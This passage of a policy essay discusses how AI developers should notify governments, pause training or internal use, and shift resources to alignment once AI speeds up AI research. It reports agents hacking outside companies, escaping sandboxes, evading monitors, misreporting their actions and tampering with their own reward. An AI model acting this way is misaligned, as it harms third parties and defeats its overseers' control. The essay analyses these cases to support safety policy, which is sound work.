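No public evidence shows that Anthropic notified any government of its determination before the amended filing of 10 November. Zinner's comparison of the three versions of the filing mentions no notice to an agency. This is weak evidence that the company gave no notice, since a confidential briefing would leave no public trace. The company may also have told California something in its regular summaries, which the state exempts from public-records requests.

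The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the only agency certain to have received the determination, because Anthropic filed the document there. SEC staff check whether a prospectus gives investors the information they need, so they have no reason to ask when the next training run starts.

The private version of Anthropic's August risk report already contained figures that, by METR's calculation, implied a factor just below 2. Anthropic could have sent those figures to officials in a confidential notice on 14 August, 88 days before the filing, without first making a determination. Reporting duties should therefore begin below the trigger, perhaps at a factor of 1.5, so that officials learn of the acceleration while the company is still debating whether it has reached 2.

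### Who in the US government could understand it

The obvious federal recipient is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which grew out of the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its staff test advanced models and can understand arguments about benchmarks. However, CAISI has had a weak legal basis. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* listed formal authorisation for CAISI among the measures Congress could still pass. Because CAISI exists by executive decision, it can receive a letter but depends on its superiors for any mandate to act on it.

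Clymer and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the American and British institutes assessed models only before their release and had no way to track models that developers used in their own research. To assess a notice about acceleration, CAISI would need data that it does not normally see.

METR's 2025 response also named federal offices with relevant expertise, such as the Chemical Security Analysis Center in the Department of Homeland Security and the nuclear nonproliferation office of the National Nuclear Security Administration. METR suggested that NIST draw on them when it sets standards for testing dangerous capabilities. Their specialists could estimate how a faster pace would affect chemical or nuclear threats, but they could not check whether the pace had doubled, so a developer that wrote only to them would leave that question unanswered.

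The best choice for an American developer is probably to send the full notice to CAISI and a short version to a senior national security official who can bring agencies together. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed a dedicated unit for this coordinating role. The unit would forecast capabilities relevant to security, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers in an emergency. The paper also asked the government to specify which agency is responsible for what, since an AI emergency could involve several departments.

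Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle than companies sometimes suggest, because the federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from release, and the developer can mark the passages it considers sensitive. Leaks and theft are a greater danger. An annex that explains exactly what caused a speed-up would be a target for theft, so the developer should show the most sensitive evidence in person rather than send it.

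### How long notice takes

The clearest recent example of a delay in telling a government comes from Australia. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, 44 to 74 days later. It told the government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after finding out and 84 days after the event.

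Google's delay was longer, at least 110 days. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google reported on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test of its cyber skills. The disclosure followed an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI was much faster after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It announced its part in the attack about a week after Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Hugging Face already knew that something had happened, whereas Anthropic had to review 141,000 evaluation runs to discover that Claude had hacked three organisations.

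These cases are an imperfect guide to a confidential notice about a trigger, because they concern incidents and most involve public disclosure. Most of the delay in the Australian case came before OpenAI discovered the incident, and a developer that has just determined that a trigger has been met is already past that stage. Its remaining delay would be comparable to the 10 to 40 days OpenAI took to message the Australian government after the discovery. Anthropic's filings suggest that the lower end is realistic, since the company revised its warning to investors twice in 15 days, with the legal care that a share sale demands.

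A developer would probably need one to two weeks after the determination to send a written notice and give a first briefing, though it could do so in two or three days if it had drafted the letter in advance. Officials would need longer to understand the finding well enough to make a decision. An office that already knows the company's data might need another two to four weeks. An office that insisted on its own study would probably need something like METR's 11 weeks, plus time to negotiate access.

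The total lead time is then three to six weeks if the recipient is prepared, and three months or more if not. Six weeks from 10 November is 22 December, early in the period when Anthropic's next generation of models is likely to arrive. A delay as long as the Australian one, 84 days, would last until 2 February, near the end of that period. At an acceleration factor of 2, about as much progress would happen in those 84 days as in five and a half months at the old pace.

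### Reporting duties or fixed limits

Some researchers want notice to be compulsory, and others want firm limits on what developers may do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier developers, and most of the others were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were split over "red lines", which the interviewers defined as limits that should prompt a major response from developers or governments.

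The objections to red lines were largely practical. A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, becomes a worse measure of the danger over time, while a broad one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. One researcher at a frontier developer called verification "a nightmare". Another participant pointed out that a limit could block useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. Several of the sceptics preferred compulsory reporting on research automation and more visibility into internal models. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models of this kind internal, and only a fifth expected public release.

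Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency. In the results, only five of the 25 clearly preferred such measures to rigid thresholds, often without being asked directly. These findings are compatible, since a person can want both reports and limits, but only the second is evidence of a preference between them. The sample is also weak evidence about the profession, because the team invited 182 people, recruited ten of the 25 through personal networks and referrals, and interviewed everyone before the incidents and measurements of 2026.

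The objection about imprecise limits also applies to reporting if the duty begins at a threshold. Anthropic's trouble with the wording of its own trigger is an example. But a mistake in reporting does much less harm. If a limit takes effect too early, a company loses months of work, whereas an unnecessary report takes some staff time and gives up a little secrecy. This is a strong reason to set reporting thresholds low, whether or not red lines are also a good idea.

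Clymer and colleagues proposed a reporting duty that would start much later. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors include researchers at Chinese and Western institutions. They recommend that developers "rapidly disclose to their home governments" any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges or grows through AI-accelerated research, including risks from models in internal use. They say developers should be ready to do this by the time AI agents could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run. They define catastrophic capabilities as the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

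A developer could follow the recommendation faithfully and still say nothing when its pace of research doubled (an acceleration factor of 2), because no specific catastrophic risk had yet appeared. The suggestions that accompany the recommendation are more useful at this earlier stage. Governments could test internal models continuously and interview or survey technical staff. Wasil and colleagues also recommend regular interviews, along with a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. The interviews and hotline would both give officials a source of information besides the company's leadership.

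### How notice fails

A notice can be too vague to act on. Officials could not tell from Anthropic's statement of 10 November which decision to examine or how soon. Companies have reasons to be vague, since any specific figure can later prove wrong and lawyers prefer to avoid that risk. A mandatory form with a field for each required detail would help, because officials can challenge an empty field more easily than a general paragraph.

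The information can also go to people who cannot assess it, such as staff at the SEC. California's Office of Emergency Services may be another example, since it mainly handles fires, floods and earthquakes. Employees inside companies can also have trouble finding the right person to tell. In one scenario by Wasil and colleagues, a developer's newest system appears to speed up its research tenfold, and some employees worry about national security but do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. A named office with a published number would remove that obstacle at little cost, provided that the staff who answer understand technical terms such as "acceleration factor".

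In the United States, the most likely failure seems to be that competent officials receive a clear notice and decide nothing. In the same scenario, national security officials have heard of an intelligence explosion and do not dismiss it, but they rank it below the threats they already follow. The politics of 2026 also favor inaction. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat, and The Indian Express reports that the president disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. Some officials may even welcome a doubled pace as an advantage over China.

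Wasil and colleagues propose writing response plans before an emergency, with triggers that activate them, and rehearsing them in drills. Clymer and colleagues add that governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly. A developer can help by asking the government for a specific decision. A message such as "We plan to let our researchers use this model from 15 January; tell us by 5 January whether you want to test it first" is much harder to ignore than a statement that the company has met a threshold.

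Notifying the government can also do harm if officials misuse the information. Chan and colleagues warn that poorly designed controls could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. Detailed notices would make this easier. Sending the same form to more than one body, such as a technical agency and a congressional committee, would make favouritism harder to hide. But more people could then leak the contents, which is another reason to keep the technical explanation of a speed-up out of the written notice.

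## Pausing training or internal use

After a government receives a notice, the research continues until officials decide what to do. A developer can stop part of its own research without anyone's permission, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so more than once in 2026. But companies and newspapers used the word "pause" that year for very different actions, some of which barely affect how much research AI does.

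### What stops and what continues

A developer that stops an RL run freezes one model partway through training. Staff can still use finished models, run small experiments and pre-train other models. Automated research slows mainly because researchers get the improved model later than planned.

Postponing pre-training delays the next base model, the general model that later training turns into a product or a research assistant. Meanwhile, the developer can keep training its existing base models, and its current models keep doing research. The developer might use the chips reserved for the postponed run for experiments, which would speed up research for a few weeks. A postponement therefore slows automated research only from the date the new model would have been ready, which may be months away.

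A waiting period is a fixed delay between the end of a model's training and its use in research on later models. Training continues and staff keep using older models. The delay acts directly on the feedback loop, because the newest model cannot yet help build its successor.

Withholding a release has almost no effect on automated research, because that research happens through internal use. For example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking users for permission. OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more RL, so development continued. Withholding a release may slow rivals a little, since some developers train their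 models on the outputs of other companies' products (distillation).

Stopping internal use has the most direct effect on automated research. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later restored a more limited way to run code and checked each type of work before allowing it again. An AI agent that cannot run code can do little AI research, so the initial restriction probably slowed automated research more than the better-known halt in RL training.

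### The pauses of 2026

| Case | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL on the latest models meant for deployment | Other development | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments | Other RL training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Work with less capable models | 11 days |
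| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Plans for more RL on the same base model | Release cancelled |
| Anthropic, autumn | Pre-training of the next frontier model | Smaller-scale research and use of current models | At least six weeks, to January |
| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Internal use | Until it is better at detecting misuse |

*Pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.*

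OpenAI announced the first two on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its safety framework. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reported a broader reason from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that progress in capabilities had sped up significantly and that OpenAI had committed to step in when capabilities began to outpace its safety work. This pause came closer than any other that year to being a response to acceleration itself.

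OpenAI would not tell The Guardian when the slowdown had begun or when the normal pace would return, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. If the two weeks were over by the announcement, the halt started by 4 August, about three weeks after the break-in. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

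Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company wrote that it had paused for several weeks its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

OpenAI's September pause started much faster. The company stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause ended on 1 October, "11 days" after it began, according to OpenAI, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It therefore began on 20 September, the day of the incident. OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw*, so the public could not have known for three weeks that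 training had resumed.

The longest delay to a training run was at Anthropic, which postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay in an essay published on 30 November, which also proposes legislation. He wrote that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. He said the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

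Anthropic's declaration that it had met its trigger cannot have prompted the decision either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company's filing of 26 October, 15 days before the declaration, already mentioned a recent choice to delay pre-training "for more than a month". Anthropic may well have had the acceleration in mind, since METR was then finishing its study, but the company cited security and alignment as its reasons.

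The postponement delays the next base model. If pre-training takes three months, a run that starts in January instead of November ends in April instead of February. Anthropic could still have a much better model this winter, because it can put its existing base models through more RL. It has also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times. This may slow automated research this winter more than postponing the training run does, depending on how many researchers would otherwise be using the model.

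### What a developer must show before restarting

A pause without a condition for restarting only delays work for an uncertain time. Of the 2026 cases, OpenAI's September pause had the most concrete test for restarting. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found ways to leave their sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down agents.

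It then reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a weak claim, since it doesn't rule out a route that takes some effort to exploit, and no outsider confirmed even that much. On 22 October METR and the safety group Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

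For its largest RL run in August, OpenAI wanted to observe how models behaved in smaller runs, check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment". It did not say how much evidence would be enough. Anthropic's condition for January is looser still. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. Readers could not tell from those statements in January whether Anthropic had met its standards.

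OpenAI has since begun to turn its conditions into a standing procedure based on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a given training run or use of a model is acceptably safe. The guidelines it published on 29 September cover RL training. They recommend, for example, tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested and blocking the run if the measure reaches a set level. But they do not cover internal deployment, and OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

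By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to customers. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. The first review matters most for automated research because it comes just before staff start using a model for practical work.

A standing review has an advantage over an emergency pause because work stops by default until someone justifies continuing, so nobody needs to have the courage to halt a run that is going well. However, OpenAI both writes the justification and judges it. Its determinations "may be reviewed" by an internal safety group, with oversight from a board committee. Mowshowitz thinks fully implementing the September guidelines would greatly improve on current practice, but he doubts it would be enough.

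OpenAI also uses pauses on a much smaller scale. During RL training and tool-based evaluations of its stronger models, staff are supposed to halt the affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. These halts barely reduce a developer's lead and need no announcement, but they respond to misbehaviour by a particular agent, so a doubling in the pace of research would not trigger one.

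Most of the restart conditions of 2026 have the same limitation. They concern whether agents can escape, whether thieves can steal the weights, or whether a model behaves well. After an AI research automation trigger, a developer would also have to show that its staff can still understand and check AI's research as fast as AI produces it. Fixing every hole in its sandboxes would not by itself show this.

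### How much a waiting period slows research

Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may not use the model to make future models more capable, but they may use it for security, alignment and other safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei, who compares a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, recommends that legislation require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

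Research does not stop during the wait, because the older models remain in use. The cost is therefore only the extra progress the new model would have brought. If W is the length of the wait, and research runs at pace p₀ with the old model and p₁ with the new one, then

progress lost (in days at the new pace) = W × (1 − p₀/p₁)

If a new model makes research 20% faster, waiting 14 days to use it delays progress by a little over two days, and waiting 90 days delays it by 15. If the model doubles the pace of research, the same waits cause delays of 7 and 45 days. The 14-day rule therefore slows Anthropic very little today.

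Waiting periods matter more if the feedback loop becomes very fast. Suppose AI does all the research and can build a better successor within days, and each generation needs the one before it. A 90-day wait would limit a developer to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. A 14-day wait would allow 26, far too many for people to study each model properly. This is a good argument for the longer period that Amodei wants written into law, and for adopting it early, when each new model brings only a modest gain in speed and waiting slows research least.

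Anthropic's recent models have been five weeks apart on average. If a developer kept this pace with a 90-day wait, it would finish two newer models before its researchers could use the first. Evaluators would have more time for each model, but they would have several to study at once.

The rule is also easy to evade. It applies to models that advance the frontier, so a developer could train a series of small improvements and claim that none of them advances it. The developer could also let staff use an unfinished version during training, because the waiting period starts only when training ends. The exemption for safety work is sensible, but much of that work, such as teaching a model to follow instructions reliably, also makes the model more useful for capabilities research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities research.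 A workable rule would need to cover unfinished versions, measure improvement against the last model that completed its wait, and give an outsider access to the usage records.

### What six weeks costs

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay (about 1.4 months) would use up almost half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest rival, or more than two thirds of a two-month lead. It would use up 23% of a six-month lead over Chinese developers, or 12% of a twelve-month lead. These shares could be larger, since Amodei gives the leads as rough upper limits.

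These figures are too pessimistic because they assume that Anthropic makes no progress during the delay. In a footnote to the essay, reported by Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, he writes that smaller-scale work continues and will recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. If it recovers a third, the delay shortens the lead by four weeks.

That recovery helps Anthropic's competitive position but makes the delay less effective at slowing AI research. At an acceleration factor of 2, stopping all research for six weeks would avoid about 2.8 baseline months of progress, and every week the company recovers reduces that figure.

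A developer can also win back its lead if it is moving faster than its rivals. Suppose Anthropic has an acceleration factor of 2 and its nearest rival has a factor of 1.4. During a six-week pause, the rival makes about 1.9 baseline months of progress. Once Anthropic restarts, it gains 0.6 baseline months on the rival every month, so it needs a little over three months to recover its previous lead. If the rival is as fast as Anthropic, Anthropic can't recover that lead by speed alone. How long the setback lasts depends on how fast rivals are moving, and Anthropic cannot see their internal data.

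A compulsory waiting period would bind all American developers equally, so none would lose ground to the others. But they would all lose time against China with each generation of models. With about three generations a year and a 20% gain in speed from each, a 90-day wait would set them back about six weeks a year, as much as Anthropic's delay. The loss would grow as each new model brought a larger gain.

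Holding back a finished model reduces a developer's lead over its competitors. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Investors do not seem to have minded the delay to pre-training. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is weak evidence, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons.

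### Whether a developer should pause alone

The best reason for a developer to pause even if others don't is that it can put the time to use immediately. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and moved staff to safety work. OpenAI discovered in September that its agents could reach the internet in ways it had not known about. Security work should come before training, because a developer cannot undo the theft of a model's weights. A lead over competitors also helps safety only if the developer uses it to slow down at some point, and the months after a trigger are a reasonable time to do so.

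A pause by one company may also encourage others to pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's responsible practices attract recruits and customers until its rivals copy them. There is little evidence so far that this works for pauses. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new Opus or Mythos model until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about six weeks later.

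However, a careful developer that slows down may hand the lead to a less careful one. Anthropic's rivals did not stop in the autumn. Freedom Bunker, in a hostile account of Amodei's essay, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that their own company's September pause had hurt it competitively and that this was a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

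Another objection is that new ideas keep accumulating while large training runs are halted, so the first model trained afterwards may be a bigger jump, which is harder to prepare for than two smaller ones. This is a strong objection to postponing pre-training but a weak one to stopping internal use, because stopping internal use also slows the research that produces new ideas.

Amodei is slowing his own company down, but he writes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

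Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the first reason counts only against a pause that leaves China out. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. He also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and he finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build AI safely or would notice if it could not. This last point is the most serious, because a promise to stop when the danger becomes clear means little without a description of the evidence that would make it clear.

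The argument about China is a weak reason to refuse a six-week delay, because on Amodei's own figures most of the lead over China would remain, even if that lead is only six months. The argument about American rivals is stronger, because six weeks could use up half or more of Anthropic's lead over them. It would be a good reason to refuse a six-month pause, but a much weaker reason to refuse a pause of a few weeks for specific security work, especially if the developer is improving faster than its rivals.

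Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a pause happened. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pre-training starts. The company would face legal risk if its filing were false, so it probably did change its schedule. But a rival deciding whether to pause too would want better evidence than a risk warning in a prospectus.

### Deciding in advance when to pause

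A developer could avoid some of these arguments by committing itself beforehand. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic removed it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported the change that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

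By Amodei's account, that condition will rarely hold, because American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's October filing as a statement that it will not slow frontier development alone, and that its business will lose to rivals unless AI takes over more of its research. Yet the same filing disclosed that Anthropic had delayed a major pre-training run without the old pledge in place, so a company may do more than it has promised. But Anthropic also chose the length of the delay and the condition for ending it.

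Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, proposed a stricter rule than Anthropic's. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025), which he calls a rough research note, treats AI that triples the pace of software progress as extremely dangerous. Software progress means improvements in algorithms, data and the use of models, as opposed to more computing power. He wants developers to pause when the pace has doubled compared with 2020–23, plausibly because of AI, unless they already have strong protections. To avoid reacting to a lucky streak, he asks for three years' worth of progress within 18 months, or one year's worth within six months if AI is very likely the cause.

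Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of overall progress, and if computing power keeps growing at the same rate, doubling that pace requires software progress to more than double. In the company's 81-fold example, computing power and algorithms had contributed equally to the earlier pace. If computing power still grows threefold a year, algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of software progress in one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. On these proportions, a developer that has doubled its overall pace has already reached the tripled software pace that Davidson considers extremely dangerous. The proportions are only an illustration, but if software had supplied two thirds of the earlier progress, its pace would still have risen to 2.5 times its earlier rate.

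Under Davidson's rule, Anthropic should therefore have paused by November unless it had the protections. Three of them have the highest priority:

- Security strong enough to stop both a well-resourced state and the developer's own best AI systems.
- Alignment, containment and monitoring good enough to guarantee that a misaligned AI is not secretly influencing how the developer trains later models.
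- A responsible outside organisation that must approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly.

Anthropic's delay is meant to improve the first two, but it does not supply the third, because the company alone decides when pre-training starts. Nor could any developer in 2026 come close to guaranteeing that a model has no hidden influence. That year, OpenAI cancelled a release because the model misreported its own actions. Taken literally, the rule could require a pause of unknown length, which makes it much harder to adopt than a six-week delay.

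Davidson also proposes limiting how fast a developer may improve its models to the pace it can manage safely. He would let a developer exceed that limit if keeping to it meant falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious" competitor. This resembles Anthropic's condition about its lead but is narrower, because the developer would have to show that the rival takes fewer precautions, not just that it is close. With several companies at the frontier, a developer looking for such a rival will usually find one, so the outside organisation that approves its other major decisions should have to approve this exception too.

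## Moving research effort to alignment

A pause improves alignment only if someone uses the time to work on it. Alignment means making a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend, and checking that they do. Whether or not it pauses, a developer that has met a trigger can shift to alignment work its people, its research compute (the computing power it spends on experiments and training rather than serving customers) or the AI agents that already do part of its research. It needs no outside approval, but the lead times are very different. A computing cluster can switch to other jobs within a day, an engineer needs weeks to learn a new field, and checking whether an alignment method worked can take longer than inventing it.

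### Choosing problems whose results can be checked

The developer first needs a list of alignment problems to work on, whatever resources it moves. It would have perhaps one to three months before the next generation of models, so it should start with problems where researchers can tell within weeks whether an attempt succeeded.

Reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training without doing the task properly, is a good example. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on whether flawed training environments make models dangerous. The company deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real RL environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In cybersecurity simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. Neither the model before this training nor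 any of several public Claude models behaved as badly in the same simulations.

The result is fairly easy to trust because of that comparison. The experiment also left Anthropic with a model it knows is misaligned. Researchers can test a new detection method on such a model by checking whether the method finds the known flaw.

Other problems have no such test. Nobody has a reliable way to find out what a model knows but does not reveal, or to supervise work that people cannot judge themselves. A developer should keep funding research on these problems but should not plan on having answers before the next model arrives.

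For each problem on the list, the developer should write down what would count as success before the work starts, and have people who are not working on the solution run the final test. Otherwise a team under pressure to finish before a training run can choose the measure that makes its method look best.

### Moving people

Anthropic began its first large staff reassignment of 2026 in early April but did not disclose it until 31 August. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers moved temporarily from pre-training and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work. Anthropic reports that most teams had met them by early summer, about two to three months after the reassignment began.

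This shows how fast a company can redirect engineers, but most of the work was not alignment. For example, the engineers cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and set the computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Such work is easy to divide up and check, since anyone with access can count the accounts or try to open a connection.

Work on Anthropic's RL environments that spring is a closer precedent for alignment. The company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge every environment that automated checks flagged, and flaws were accumulating. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software while the environments' builders tested and repaired them. The builders flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated each one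 only after fixing it. They needed little retraining because they were repairing their own work, which is probably why a month was enough.

Mathur reports that in the autumn Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the RL, pre-training and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. On 30 November Amodei announced that more than 100 others would follow, including some senior technical leaders. Those figures cover all four areas, so the number of new alignment researchers could be much smaller.

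Anthropic plans to start its postponed pre-training run in January, one to two months after the announcement, but the spring reassignment took two to three months. If the latest arrivals take as long, the run will begin before they finish, unless Anthropic extends the delay.

Newcomers also take up experienced researchers' time. Suppose 50 alignment researchers each spend a fifth of their week teaching 100 newcomers. The team loses the work of ten researchers and breaks even only once the newcomers are a tenth as productive as their teachers. This might take days for RL researchers, but it could take a month or more for product engineers who have never trained a model, so those engineers are more useful in security or in building test software.

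Reassigning people would probably take one to two weeks, and they would need another month or two to become fully useful in an unfamiliar area. They could probably finish well-defined engineering work two to three months after reassignment begins, but new research results usually take longer. A developer can speed up reassignment by keeping a list of who would move, to which project, and who would take over their old duties.

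### Moving compute

To move compute to alignment research, a developer needs to decide what share alignment gets, update the software that assigns jobs to chips, and have experiments ready to run. The first two steps can take a day. A shortage of experiments is more likely to cause delay, because a small team that gets six times as many chips may not have six times as many good experiments prepared.

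Security rules can further delay the shift to alignment. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI required stronger isolation for research on its most capable models. About five weeks later, a significant number of jobs involving its Astra model were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs first. When secure capacity is short, giving these jobs priority shifts compute towards alignment without a formal budget change, but only until the backlog clears.

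A simple example shows what a large shift could achieve. Suppose a developer raises alignment from 5% to 30% of its research compute. Alignment then gets six times as much as before. Everything else falls from 95% to 70%, a cut of 26%. If output in each area grows with the square root of its compute, alignment output rises to √6, or about 2.4 times its old level, while capability output falls by about 14%. The square root is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

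| Output grows in proportion to | Alignment output | Capability output |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 6 times | Down 26% |
| The square root of compute | 2.4 times | Down 14% |
| The fourth root of compute | 1.6 times | Down 7% |

*Effect of raising alignment from 5% to 30% of research compute.*

The trade looks good in every row because alignment starts from a small share. If alignment already had a 20% share, adding the same 25 percentage points would raise its output only 1.5 times and cut capability output by 17%. No one can tell which case is closer to the truth unless developers publish their actual shares.

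On the square-root assumption, three months at the higher share would produce as much alignment work as about seven months at the old one. If the first month is spent preparing experiments, that falls to just under six months. The effect on the pace of capabilities is small by comparison. If the pace falls in line with capability output, an acceleration factor of 2 drops to about 1.7, and three months bring 5.2 baseline months of progress instead of 6. Moving compute is therefore worthwhile for the extra alignment work, but a developer that mainly wants to slow down should pause something instead.

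OpenAI's experience suggests that developers may not keep promises of this kind. In July 2023 it pledged to give a new "superalignment" team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had been struggling for compute, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never delivered the promised fifth.

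The pledge was also poorly worded, because a fifth of the compute secured by a fixed date becomes a smaller share of the total as the company buys more chips. If total compute tripled each year, that amount would be under 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. A better commitment would be a percentage of current research compute, reserved in the scheduling software and reported every month. The company could still break this commitment, but staff would see that within weeks.

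In its August 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that it was continuing "to invest aggressively in alignment research", without giving a share of compute.

### Moving AI agents

AI agents could provide the extra labour that a sudden increase in compute requires. They need no retraining, and a developer can start hundreds of them on a new problem in an afternoon. Establishing whether their results are good is harder. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. The study has close ties to Anthropic, whose models did the research.

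The team chose ten failures for which good tests exist:

- deception
- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief
- jailbreaks, in which a user tricks the model into a harmful task
- prompt injection, in which the model obeys instructions hidden in its data
- power seeking
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

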